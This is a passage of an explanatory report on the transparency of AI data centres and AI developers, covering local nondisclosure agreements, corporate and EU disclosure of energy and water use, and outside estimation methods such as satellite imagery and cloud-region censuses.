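Most of these laws cover the resources a site uses, but residents often struggle earlier to find out who wants to build it. A company looking for land commonly sets up a limited liability company with an unrelated name, gives the project a code name and asks local officials to sign a nondisclosure agreement before it tells them anything. The officials then discuss land, tax relief, water and power in private. Many states do not require such companies to name their owners publicly, so a resident who looks one up may find only a lawyer or a registered agent.

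The Washington Post described a typical case in 2019. Officials in Midlothian, Texas, approved more than $10 million in tax breaks for a data centre whose developer called itself Sharka LLC. About two months later, after the project was formally approved, the city revealed that Sharka was Google.

The best-known systematic count of local nondisclosure agreements covers only Virginia. Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby of the University of Mary Washington requested records from localities there and reported in 2025 that 25 of the 31 with existing or proposed data centres had signed them. Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres, so its officials have had more occasion to sign than most. The count also doesn't show what each agreement hid or for how long, and an agreement that lapses before the zoning vote does much less harm than one that covers water use for the life of the site.

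A nondisclosure agreement generally cannot override a state's public records law. It can require a city to warn the company about a records request and to claim every available exemption. The trade-secret exemption is usually the most useful. Vindman's bill would only expose such agreements. Another bill in Congress, the No Harm Data Centers Act, would stop courts from enforcing them against public officials in disputes over data centre construction, according to Congress Docket.

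### Google's water in The Dalles

In 2005, Google came to The Dalles, a small city on the Columbia River in Oregon. It worked through a company called Design LLC, and local officials signed confidentiality agreements. The city supplied the water, so it knew how much Google used, but residents did not.

In 2021 Google wanted to add two data centres, and the city negotiated an agreement under which the company would pay for $28.5 million of improvements to the water system. The Oregonian newspaper asked the city for figures on Google's past water use, but the city refused, saying they were a trade secret. The county's district attorney, who decides such appeals in Oregon, ordered their release. The city went to court to block the order, and Google covered the city's legal costs.

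The council approved the water agreement in November 2021, before that dispute was resolved. The city gave way in December 2022 and released ten years of figures. Google's data centres used 355 million gallons (1.3 billion litres) in 2021, more than a quarter of all the water the city consumed and nearly three times what they had used five years earlier.

The public could then judge the agreement, but only a year after the vote. The figures might not have changed the result, because Google was paying for the works and was a large local taxpayer. But residents who wanted stricter terms, such as a cap on use in dry years, had to argue without the one figure that would have supported them. Disclosure had a more lasting effect on Google, which dropped its claim that its water use there was secret and now publishes yearly water figures for its own sites.

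### The developers' case for confidentiality

Developers have a good reason for secrecy at the start. If Google needs five adjoining farms worth $2 million each and has already bought four, the owner of the fifth can hold out for $10 million after learning who the buyer is. Companies also look at many sites that they never develop, and publicizing each one would alarm residents needlessly and show competitors where the companies plan to expand.

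This argument no longer applies once the builder has bought the land or holds an option on it at a fixed price. A nondisclosure agreement that ended then, or thirty days before the first public vote, would protect almost everything a buyer legitimately needs to keep secret.

The industry also argues that power and water figures are proprietary, Inside Climate News reports. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, raised security concerns about AB 93, according to Particle News. A competitor could use detailed load figures to work out how fast a company is filling a site with chips. But as with the EU's confidentiality clause, neither argument is a good reason to hide a yearly water total.

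A third objection is that new reports duplicate old ones. Opponents of the California bills argued that existing law already gives local water agencies what they need for planning, according to the Water Education Foundation's *California Legislature passes data center water bill. Will Newsom veto again?*. That is a fair point about the agencies, which meter their own customers, but the public may not see what they collect. The city of The Dalles had the water-use figures and spent thirteen months keeping them from its residents.

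Secrecy can also reduce public support for developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Colorado Can Mandate Data Center Transparency* (2026) blames a lack of monitoring and openness for "a near-complete loss" of public trust in data centres, and recommends independent monitoring of air and temperature at the fence. The memo does not test that explanation against others, such as rising electricity bills. Disclosing exactly what a site uses may also reduce support for it further.

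### Where the public can refuse or set terms

**Zoning and permits.** A builder that wants to put a data centre on farmland usually needs the council or county board to rezone it, which requires public notice, a hearing and a vote. If the land is already zoned for such use, an official may have to approve any application that meets the written rules, without a vote. Courts can overturn a rezoning if the public notice was inadequate. In Prince William County, Virginia, supervisors approved rezoning for one of the world's largest planned data centre developments in December 2023, but a judge voided the decision in August 2025 because the county had not given proper notice of the hearing. The developers' plans have since collapsed.

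**Bans and moratoria.** A moratorium stops approvals for a fixed time while a government writes rules. New York has adopted a one-year pause on new large data centres. In New Jersey, at least 38 municipalities had voted to block them by August 2026, according to the campaign group that Knapp cites. News From The States reports that developers have challenged New Jersey bans in court and attribute them to "public hysteria".

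**Utility commissions.** State commissions set the prices and conditions on which monopoly utilities sell electricity. Their hearings are slow and technical, but consumer groups can join as parties, demand documents from the utility and question its witnesses under oath, which few town councils can offer. Special contracts between a utility and one large customer are often confidential, which weakens this oversight. Alabama legislators have proposed closer oversight of such contracts, according to EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry.

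**Large-load tariffs.** A tariff is a public price list with conditions, and one written for data centres can replace private bargaining. It addresses the risk that a utility builds lines and substations for a campus that never opens and its other customers pay for them. Ohio's commission ruled in July 2025 that new data centres in the territory of the utility AEP Ohio must pay, for up to twelve years, for at least 85% of the power they reserve. A site that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40 would therefore pay for 85. AEP Ohio's queue of proposed data centres then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Much of the queue had evidently been speculative, which became clear without any disclosure requirement. New Jersey created a separate rate class for data centres in July 2026.

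Aton (2026) reports in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* that PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states, has proposed a register of large power users that could lose some of their supply during shortages. In a filing described by Howland (2026) in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, the Department of Energy argued that continuously tracking whether projects open, shrink or disappear would help to charge the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible for them. Both proposals would use the information to decide who pays or who gets cut off, which gives the grid operator a strong reason to make sure it is accurate.

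**Community benefits agreements** are contracts in which a developer promises a town benefits such as road improvements, money for schools or limits on noise. In August 2026, the New Jersey governor's office sent municipalities guidance on negotiating them. A town can enforce such a contract years after it has lost the power to refuse a permit, and could use it to require the developer to publish monthly water use even where state law does not. But the town has to secure these terms before it approves the project, and officials who cannot tell residents who the developer is will struggle to find out what residents want.

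### Information or the power to refuse?

Local opposition now stops a noticeable number of projects. Heatmap Pro, a research service, counted at least 25 US projects cancelled amid local opposition in 2025, according to PYMNTS. The Water Foundation reports 20 in the first quarter of 2026 alone, worth $41.7 billion in planned investment, along with more than 100 new local campaigns. The two counts may use different definitions, so the apparent increase is uncertain. The 20 cancellations are equivalent to less than 1% of the nearly 3,000 data centres in development in the country. Developers also drop projects because they cannot get power or finance, and counting cancellations that followed protests does not separate these causes from local opposition.

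Rough evidence from New Jersey and The Dalles suggests that the power to refuse does more to stop data centres than information does. In New Jersey, 38 municipalities voted to block them before any operator had reported under the new law. They needed only to know that a data centre might come and to have the authority to stop it, not measurements of water use. In The Dalles, residents got excellent figures only after the council had voted.

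Information seems to matter more for the terms of a project than for whether it goes ahead. In Tucson, Arizona, county supervisors agreed in June 2025 to sell and rezone land for a development called Project Blue, while a nondisclosure agreement hid the name of the company that would use it. The news site Arizona Luminaria then found Amazon Web Services named in a county memo, and public meetings turned to how much water the site would need. In August the city council voted unanimously against annexing the land, which would have brought it city water. The vote forced the developer to change its plans, and the argument over water led it to choose a design that cooled the servers without city water. The state's utility commission approved the project's electricity contract in December.

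A town that can refuse projects but knows little about them will tend to reject good and bad ones alike, or accept whichever developer is friendliest. Some of the projects it rejects will also continue outside its jurisdiction. Project Blue stayed on the same land, outside the city limits, and a builder turned away by one New Jersey township can try the next. State rules such as AB 2469 limit this because every city and county in California has to ask for the same water figures. A developer can still move to Nevada, however.

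## What AI companies disclose about the compute and energy of their models

The reporting laws in Europe and the United States apply to buildings. A building's meter doesn't show how much electricity went into one AI model, and a popular model runs in many buildings, so outsiders who want figures for a model depend mostly on what its developer chooses to publish. Surveys of these disclosures are good evidence of what companies report, but the researchers don't check the figures against meter readings.

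### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

A foundation model is a large AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that people can adapt to many uses. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score the developers of these models on 100 yes-or-no questions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest results, from December 2025.

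Nine of the questions concern compute. The first six cover how much compute the final training run used, how much the whole project used including experiments, how long training took, which hardware the company used, who provided it and how the company divides compute among its teams. The last three cover the final training run's energy use, carbon emissions and water use.

The researchers asked 23 companies to fill in a report, and seven did. For six others, including Anthropic and Mistral, the researchers wrote the report themselves from public documents and used an AI agent to search for anything they had missed. Two people scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then correct or add to their answers, which raised the average score by almost ten points. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined to take part and received no score.

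A company earns a point by giving a clear enough answer, whether or not the answer is true, and some points don't require a number. For example, a developer that rents its computing can earn the point for energy use by stating that it lacks the figure and naming the company that has it. This is fair to developers that rent, but a high score therefore doesn't guarantee usable data.

### Who answered the compute questions

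The average score on compute was 26%. IBM and Writer, which both sell AI models to businesses, answered all nine questions, and no other company answered more than four. They were the only two to disclose the compute, energy and water used in their final training runs. The models they described were cheap by the industry's standards. IBM put the full cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million, and Writer put the cost of its own at $7–8 million. Developers disclosed least about the models that Epoch AI estimates took the most compute to train.

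Nine of the 13 companies disclosed who provides their compute, which was the only compute question that most of them answered. Seven of the nine said they used their own machines. The other two, AI21 Labs and Writer, between them named Amazon, Google and the smaller cloud company Lambda Labs as outside suppliers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney did not name a provider. The index is therefore little help in tracing a chain of leases like the one in Abilene.

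### Why the average fell

The average score across all 100 questions was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025. Companies have changed less than the fall suggests, because 55 of the questions in the latest edition are new and the researchers made others stricter. They also added four companies, two of which tied for the lowest score.

Some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously given, which is better evidence of a decline. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that training its model had taken 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and 570,000–760,000 kilowatt-hours. In 2025 it gave neither figure for its new model and referred to its cloud providers' sustainability programmes. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta stopped giving the number of chips it had used, but still gave the type and the total hours they ran. The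 share of invited companies that submitted a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

The index prompted companies to disclose new information for a while. In 2024 they did so on an average of 16.6 questions each. This shows that a public score can change what companies disclose, though the later withdrawals suggest that it cannot make them keep disclosing it. The scores do not measure whether companies use less energy, so a developer could halve its consumption without gaining a point. It could also gain a point by publishing its consumption, even if the figure were very high.

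### What seven large companies publish

The index scored the flagship models of May 2025, most of which have since been replaced, and it covers models more than data centres. The big owners of infrastructure also publish yearly environmental reports. Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam, ranked these reports by openness for Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* in July 2026. He put Meta first, followed by Google and Microsoft at about the same level, and Amazon last. Meta had not yet published its 2026 report, so its ranking is based on older figures.

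The table combines his comparison with the findings of the index and the companies' own statements about single prompts.

| Company | What it publishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Energy efficiency; water, including the water used to generate its electricity; carbon from training Llama 4 | Energy and water of the training run |
| Google | Energy efficiency; water use at its own sites; energy, carbon and water of a median text prompt | A company-wide WUE; the number of prompts; training compute |
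| Microsoft | Power and water metrics for individual data centre locations | Water used to generate its electricity |
| Amazon | A company-wide WUE, the best of the four | Its total electricity use; training compute |
| OpenAI | Its computing capacity in gigawatts; energy and water of an average prompt | The method behind the prompt figures; training compute |
| Anthropic | No answer to any of the index's nine compute questions | Compute, energy and water |
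| Mistral | Carbon and water of a typical response from an older model | Compute and energy of the newer model that the index scored |

Each company tends to publish the measures on which it does well. Amazon reports the best water ratio but withholds its electricity use. Google does well on energy but publishes no company-wide figure for water usage effectiveness (WUE), because it says an average would hide its efforts to use less water in dry places. De Vries-Gao estimates from Google's other data that Google would rank last of the four companies on this measure. Google's objection is reasonable, but it could publish both the average and local figures.

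A company's reported water use depends heavily on whether it counts the water used to generate its electricity. De Vries-Gao calculated from Meta's 2025 disclosures that this indirect use was about 24 times the amount its data centres used directly. Nobody can tell whether that ratio is typical, because the other companies don't publish comparable figures. Peter Gleick, co-founder of the Pacific Institute, a water research group, told Axios that it is "probably not totally fair" to hold technology companies responsible for the indirect use, though he thinks raising the question would push them towards renewable sources that need less water.

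### Google's estimate for one prompt

In August 2025 Google published the most detailed account so far of the energy an AI company uses to answer a question. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), enough to run a television for about nine seconds. The researchers measured power at the machines that serve Gemini, added overhead using each campus's PUE, and divided by the number of prompts.

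| Part of the total | Energy per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips while working | 0.14 Wh |
| Ordinary processors and memory in the same machines | 0.06 Wh |
| Machines kept idle for busy periods or failures | 0.02 Wh |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 Wh |

Many earlier studies counted only the energy used by the chips. Elsworth and colleagues calculated that this method, applied only to Google's most efficient data centres, would have given 0.10 Wh. Their broader figure is an improvement, and it makes Google look less efficient than the narrow one does.

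Google's estimate still leaves out training, data storage, the user's own device and the networks outside Google's data centres. It also covers only text, not images or video. The water figure, 0.26 millilitres, is the prompt's energy (excluding overhead) multiplied by the average water usage effectiveness (WUE) of Google's data centres, and excludes water used to generate the electricity. If Meta's 24-to-1 ratio of water used for electricity generation to water used at its data centres held for Google, the total would be about 6.5 millilitres.

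Google's published "median" energy per prompt is the average for one of its models, not the median of individually measured prompts. Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and published the figure for the model that handled the middle prompt.

Suppose an assistant answers 100 prompts with three models, one of them a "reasoning" model that works through many intermediate steps.

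| Model | Prompts | Energy per prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 | 0.2 Wh | 12 Wh |
| Medium | 30 | 0.5 Wh | 15 Wh |
| Reasoning | 10 | 10 Wh | 100 Wh |

The median is 0.2 Wh. Multiplying it by 100 prompts gives 20 Wh, but the assistant used 127 Wh. If ten more prompts moved from the medium model to the reasoning model, the total would rise to 222 Wh and the median would stay at 0.2 Wh.

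Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few heavy prompts distort the average. That makes sense for describing a typical user, but the heavy prompts are the ones that matter for a power grid. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2026) summarises tests by the AI Energy Score project, which found that reasoning models used 30 times as much energy on average as models without reasoning.

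Google found that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. A switch to a smaller model for the median prompt could explain part of this fall, even if the heaviest prompts used as much energy as before. Axios reports that Google's total emissions and water use have meanwhile kept rising.

Other developers' figures are hard to compare with Google's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT prompt used about 0.34 Wh, but he did not explain what that included. Ebert and colleagues cite an estimate of 2.5 billion ChatGPT requests a day. At 0.34 Wh each, these would use 850 megawatt-hours a day, or a steady 35 megawatts. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, more than fifty times as much. Training, research, other products and spare machines could explain most of the gap, but so could an average that omits much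 of the energy used, and outsiders cannot tell which.

Mistral reported 45 millilitres of water for a typical 400-token response, more than 170 times Google's figure for a prompt. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Mistral's figure comes from a life-cycle assessment, which normally includes making the hardware and generating the power, so the difference doesn't show that Google is 170 times more efficient.

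### Two ways to count carbon

Companies can calculate the emissions from the electricity they use in two ways. The location-based method multiplies the amount of electricity by the local grid's average emissions per unit of electricity. The market-based method uses the emissions of the power sources the company has paid for, such as through long-term contracts and renewable energy certificates.

Meta reports that training its Llama 4 models caused an estimated 1,999 tonnes of emissions by the location-based method and zero by the market-based one. Both figures cover the same electricity use, but the second is zero because Meta buys enough clean energy over a year to match all the electricity it uses.

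An outsider can roughly check the first number, 1,999 tonnes. Meta stated that training took 7.38 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which draw up to 0.7 kilowatts each. At that power, the chips would use about 5.2 million kilowatt-hours before overhead, which works out to 387 grams per kilowatt-hour. Google's location-based average for 2024 was 345 grams, so Meta's figure is plausible. But Meta based its figure on the chips' maximum power rating, so this checks its arithmetic more than its actual electricity use.

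Google published its carbon figure per prompt using only the market-based method. Its market-based average for 2024 was 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, so the 0.00024 kilowatt-hours used per prompt produce 0.023 grams. Google adds 0.010 grams, mostly for making the hardware, and reports a total of 0.03 grams. With the location-based average, the electricity alone would come to 0.083 grams and the total to about 0.09 grams, three times the published figure.

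The location-based result is the better guide to what a data centre adds to its grid's emissions. In the market-based result, companies get credit for paying for clean power, which can be a real contribution when a contract gets a new wind farm built. When a company publishes both, readers can see how much of its claim depends on these purchases.

Neither method works well for data centres that generate their own power. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), which proposes a way for companies to count the emissions from the AI services they buy, reports that about 30% of planned US data centre capacity is due to have its own generation, nearly three-quarters of it powered by natural gas. Grid averages do not include these plants. If the operator owns the plant, its emissions count as direct emissions, so a figure that covers only purchased electricity would omit them.

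### The EU's confidential documents

The EU's AI Act is the main law that requires figures for individual models. Since August 2025, developers of "general-purpose" models, roughly the same as foundation models, have had to document the compute used in training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption.

Developers do not have to publish any of this information. Ebert and colleagues explain that the documents go to authorities bound by confidentiality, so researchers, campaign groups and the public cannot see them. The Green Software Foundation adds that the Act sets no standard way of measuring energy and does not require developers to report carbon emissions, so even the regulator may struggle to compare two companies' figures.

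The Act is also unclear about whether it covers inference, the computing that a finished model does when people use it, because its wording refers to the model's development. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) argues that the Act should be read to cover inference. Most large developers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, under which they agree to document inference compute, but a company can leave the code and show compliance another way. The gap matters because final training runs are a shrinking part of total compute. Ebert and colleagues cite an estimate that these runs took only 5.7% of OpenAI's compute budget in 2024, while research and development took 64.5%.

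The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, examine models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). An amending law has delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later, Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, published when that law was still a proposal, noted that it would not change the powers over general-purpose models. The article also cites a report that found the office's planned staff and budget too small for the work.

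The European Commission put off work on a method for estimating AI's energy consumption, according to an internal document reported in Bertuzzi (2026), *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the Commission has since consulted on how to measure the energy AI consumes in both training and use, for a study that may lead to an energy label. However, MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reports that the AI Act gives the Commission no legal basis for such a label.

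In October 2025 Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the code weakens the AI Act by excusing developers who lack energy data, although the Act requires at least an estimate. In his view, this makes the duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to address these concerns. Lagodinsky's objection seems strong, because a developer that can avoid the duty by not having data has a reason not to collect any.

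### Why companies stay silent

Companies give several reasons for withholding figures. Google told the index's researchers that a model's training compute, combined with its size and architecture, could show competitors how it was built and help attackers reverse-engineer it. Anthropic called the information proprietary on 27 of the 100 questions. Google also cited the lack of an industry standard for environmental figures. That reason is weaker now that Google has published its own method and urged others to adopt it, though the method does not cover training.

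Ebert and colleagues reply that trade secrets are no reason to hide the energy used in inference. The total depends on the model's design, the software, how the company groups prompts together, how often it reuses stored answers and how it cools the building, and a competitor could not work out all of these from one number. This argument is convincing for a yearly total but less so for a single training run, because anyone who knows which chips a company used can reverse the Llama 4 calculation, converting energy into chip-hours and then into a fair estimate of compute.

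Disclosure may also benefit AI companies, because a provider with favourable figures could lower the emissions its customers report by publishing them. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* cites research finding that laboratory tests overstate the energy of inference by 4 to 20 times, because they miss savings that are only possible at scale. In the paper's own example, a company spends $100,000 a year on a leading model. An estimate based on that spending gives 13.4 tonnes of emissions, while one based on the provider's own data would give 3.2–4.5 tonnes.

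The index offers some support for the idea that business customers lead developers to disclose more. Its three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, which need to know about a model before they build products on it. But Amazon also does, and it scored only 39, so the evidence comes from three fairly small developers. Boris Gamazaychikov, a co-author of the paper by Ebert and colleagues, told Axios that he expects customer pressure to achieve more than regulation in the near future. He runs a firm that advises companies on the environmental impact of AI, so he has a commercial interest in that pressure.

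### Proposals for compulsory figures

In June 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on AI companies to publish the full environmental impact of their systems, according to UN University's *UN Secretary-General Launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026), but companies are not required to comply.

Ebert and colleagues want the EU to make disclosure compulsory. Under their plan, developers would publish the yearly energy use, carbon emissions and water use of each AI system, such as ChatGPT or Claude. They would also report the number of queries, how energy use varies between light and heavy queries, and the share of answers served from a cache. Developers would also name the regions where the computing happens, because the carbon intensity of electricity varies more than fivefold across the United States. Independent testers would run every model on the same tasks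 and hardware, and users would see the results as a star rating.

The yearly total would fix the main weakness of today's per-prompt figures, and the supporting numbers would make the total harder to fake. If a company reported 1 billion kilowatt-hours and 1 trillion queries, its average would be 1 Wh per query, so if it claimed that almost all queries used 0.2 Wh, the rest would have to use far more. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* suggests reporting electricity per token for each model instead. Customers could use that figure to work out their own footprint, since they already track tokens to control costs, but the public could not calculate a total unless the developer also published how many tokens it had processed.

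Both plans depend on data that a developer may not have if it rents its computing power. If a law required only the developer to report, the developer would have to ask its suppliers for meter readings they have no duty to provide. The reporting duty would also have to cover cloud providers and the companies that run their data centres.

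## Measuring data centres from outside

AI developers and the companies that rent data centres to them can both withhold their figures. Researchers and campaigners estimate what the owners do not publish by using aerial images of large data centres, the permit applications that builders have to file, and the information that cloud providers have to give customers about which chips they rent out.

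### From cooling towers to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the nonprofit estimates the size of the largest AI data centres. Its researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements and social media, and sometimes by accident. While looking for one of Meta's sites, they came across new ones belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. They follow construction on free, low-resolution satellite images and buy sharper ones to count the equipment.

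Unlike a warehouse, an AI data centre has large cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation. The generators usually burn diesel, so the operator needs an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often install enough generators to power the whole site, so their total capacity is a rough guide to the site's peak power demand. This guide is becoming less reliable because many of the largest AI sites now have much less backup.

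Cooling equipment provides a separate estimate. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a site cannot run more chips than it can cool. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts a unit's cooling capacity from features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area.

One building on Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, every 3 gallons a minute can remove 4,396 watts of heat, which puts the capacity at 144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts, or 211.7 MW. The two figures differ by less than 1%.

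Lights and power supplies also give off heat, so the computing equipment must use less than 210.5 MW. Epoch AI assumes that a hyperscaler's site draws at most 1.2 times the power of its computing equipment. The building's computing equipment should therefore use between 175 MW (210.5 ÷ 1.2) and 210.5 MW. For the whole campus, Epoch AI estimates 237 MW.

The last step is to estimate the number of chips from the power. Epoch AI infers the types of chip from its records of what Google was acquiring when each part of the site opened. It assumes that for every watt a Google AI chip uses, the rest of the server and the network use another 0.74 watts, so the chips themselves would use 237 ÷ 1.74 = 136 MW. Dividing that by the rated power of each type gives the number of chips, which Epoch AI converts into computing capacity equal to 199,000 Nvidia H100s.

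Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For Omaha, that means 169 to 332 MW, or 142,000 to 279,000 H100 equivalents if the chip types are right, which they may not be. Epoch AI projects that the campus's power will grow by 67% by the third quarter of 2028 while its computing capacity grows 4.5-fold, because newer chips do far more work per watt. An outsider who guesses the wrong generation of chip could therefore make a much larger error in estimating computing capacity than power.

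### How good the estimates are

In Epoch AI's own comparisons, the cooling model's results were between 77% and 118% of the reference values. This range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted the model to fit the same values, many of which were also estimates. They knew the actual cooling capacity in only two cases, though the model was almost exactly right in both. Product specifications suggest that its results could be wrong by a factor of two.

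Outside estimates benefit from several kinds of evidence. For the Stargate campus in Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources, which gave figures from 139 to 190 MW per building, and it settled on 147 MW. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW. They recognised that figure as unrealistic for a building of that size, but a smaller error of the same kind might have gone unnoticed.

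Professional trackers also disagree with each other. Epoch AI expected Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, to be the first to reach a gigawatt, while the research company SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth, according to the newsletter article *Data Centers 2026*. Outsiders will struggle to find out why. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis sells its model privately, and that Epoch AI publishes its method without explaining in detail how to read satellite images.

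Epoch AI covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of computing power. It estimates that these sites hold 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, so it could be missing between 21% and 70%.

These figures are for capacity, and sites typically average 60–80% of it. The Omaha campus could draw about 237 × 1.2 = 284 MW at its peak, so at that rate it would use 1.5 to 2.0 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) a year. Allowing for a 1.4-fold error in the power estimate widens the range to 1.1–2.8 TWh. A grid planner could conclude from this that the campus is a very large customer, but an electricity bill would be far more precise.

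### A census of cloud regions

Cloud providers keep the number of chips at each location secret, but they have to tell customers where to rent each type. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins used this information to map AI computing around the world. In October 2023 they went through the websites and customer interfaces of six large providers, three American and three Chinese. They listed every "cloud region", a cluster of linked data centres near a named city, and recorded which of five Nvidia chips a customer could rent there.

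Lehdonvirta and colleagues found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, while most countries had none. Of these regions, 101 in 30 countries offered AI chips. China had 27 such regions and the United States 22, but the newest chip, the H100, was available in only nine regions, eight of them American and one Dutch. The researchers call countries with chips suited to training AI models the "Compute North" and those whose chips are better suited to running finished models the "Compute South". ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports an updated count of 225 regions, 132 of them with AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, 24 of which had hardware for training.

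Researchers can record which chips cloud providers offer to buyers. This method is cheap, and anyone can repeat it. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* describes a version covering nine providers that account for over 70% of global spending on public cloud services. The method is also hard for a provider to evade, since hiding a chip from researchers would mean hiding it from buyers.

This method counts a region with fifty H100s the same as one with fifty thousand. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, three of them from large cloud providers, and none would or could give quantities. The original census also left out Google's own AI chips and all private clusters. A campus rented entirely by one AI developer doesn't have to appear in any public list of services, so the method could easily miss some of the largest sites. Its results are better evidence of which governments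 have AI chips on their territory than of how many chips are there.

### Reserved and unused power in the Netherlands

The research group Leitmotiv found that two-thirds of the grid capacity available to Dutch data centres was unused. It relied on the operators' own figures, taken from their compulsory EU reports.

Leitmotiv's dashboard, *Data Center Transparency*, defines the utilisation rate as the power of the installed computing equipment divided by the total power the building has reserved. A site that reserves 30 MW and holds 10 MW of equipment has a rate of 33%. The dashboard gives 100% as the ideal, but no site can reach that, because cooling needs power too. With a PUE of 1.3, this site could run at most 23 MW of equipment (30 ÷ 1.3), a rate of 77%. But servers rarely run at full power, so a site may draw less electricity than the rate implies.

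Leitmotiv estimates that 160 Dutch buildings had to file a report, so the 104 reports are also an incomplete sample. Microsoft and Google had submitted blank forms or nothing, according to Techzine's *How much energy do Microsoft and Google consume?*, so the finding may not hold for the largest sites. The government was partly to blame, because its forms had let companies leave out confidential figures, as the climate minister told parliament in a written answer (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Jimmy Dijk (SP)*, 2026). For 2026 the government asked companies to supply all the figures and mark the confidential ones.

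Unused reservations matter because other customers are waiting. More than 14,000 Dutch businesses are on waiting lists for a new or larger connection, according to NL Times' *Microsoft data center uses 1% of all Dutch electricity* (2026). The law firm Loyens & Loeff distinguishes physical congestion, when customers use up the capacity, from congestion on paper, when they have only contracted for it. Confusing the two produces very different figures. Metropoolregio Amsterdam's 2023 presentation *Vraag en antwoord kennissessie datacenters en presentatie rapport* collected four figures for the peak power of data centres around the city, ranging from 248 to 2,500 MW.

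Leitmotiv's finding is a stronger argument for taking back reservations that nobody uses than for building nothing, because some of the unused capacity belongs to new data centres that are still filling up. In a later estimate for Leitmotiv, *How many more data centers can one Dutch province handle?*, van Veen and von Witzleben (2026) assume that a site uses 22% of its power in its first two years and 45% by its fifth. Campaigners have drawn more from the finding than it supports. SOMO's *EU’s data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power* uses it to question whether Europe needs to triple its data centre capacity, as the European Commission proposes.

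Another of Leitmotiv's estimates has been partly checked. Early in 2026 it estimated that Microsoft's Dutch data centres used almost 1.4% of the country's electricity. In July the Netherlands Enterprise Agency published a figure for the oldest of Microsoft's very large Dutch sites, at Middenmeer, which used 1.17 TWh in 2025, or 1.0% of the national total. Microsoft has other sites and also rents from several operators, so these could plausibly account for the remaining 0.4%. NL Times reports that Google still had not released its figures.

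### Gas turbines in Memphis

In Memphis, Tennessee, outside measurement contradicted an official statement within about two weeks. Elon Musk's company xAI had installed gas turbines to power Colossus 1, its first large data centre there. On 9 April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group that brings environmental lawsuits, photographed 35 turbines from the air, more than double the number previously disclosed. The mayor replied that only 15 were running.

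An ordinary photograph could not show whether the turbines were running, because a turbine looks much the same on or off. So on 24 April the group flew over again with a thermal camera, which detects heat. More than 30 turbines were running, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*.

Thermal images do not measure pollution. Inside Climate News' *In South Memphis, Elon Musk’s Colossus Operated Gas Turbines Without Appropriate Permits* reports the group's estimate that the turbines could emit over 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, which form smog, but this is not a measurement of actual emissions. A monitor in a nearby street would measure what people breathe, but because the city already fails national smog standards, it would be hard to tell how much of the pollution came from xAI.

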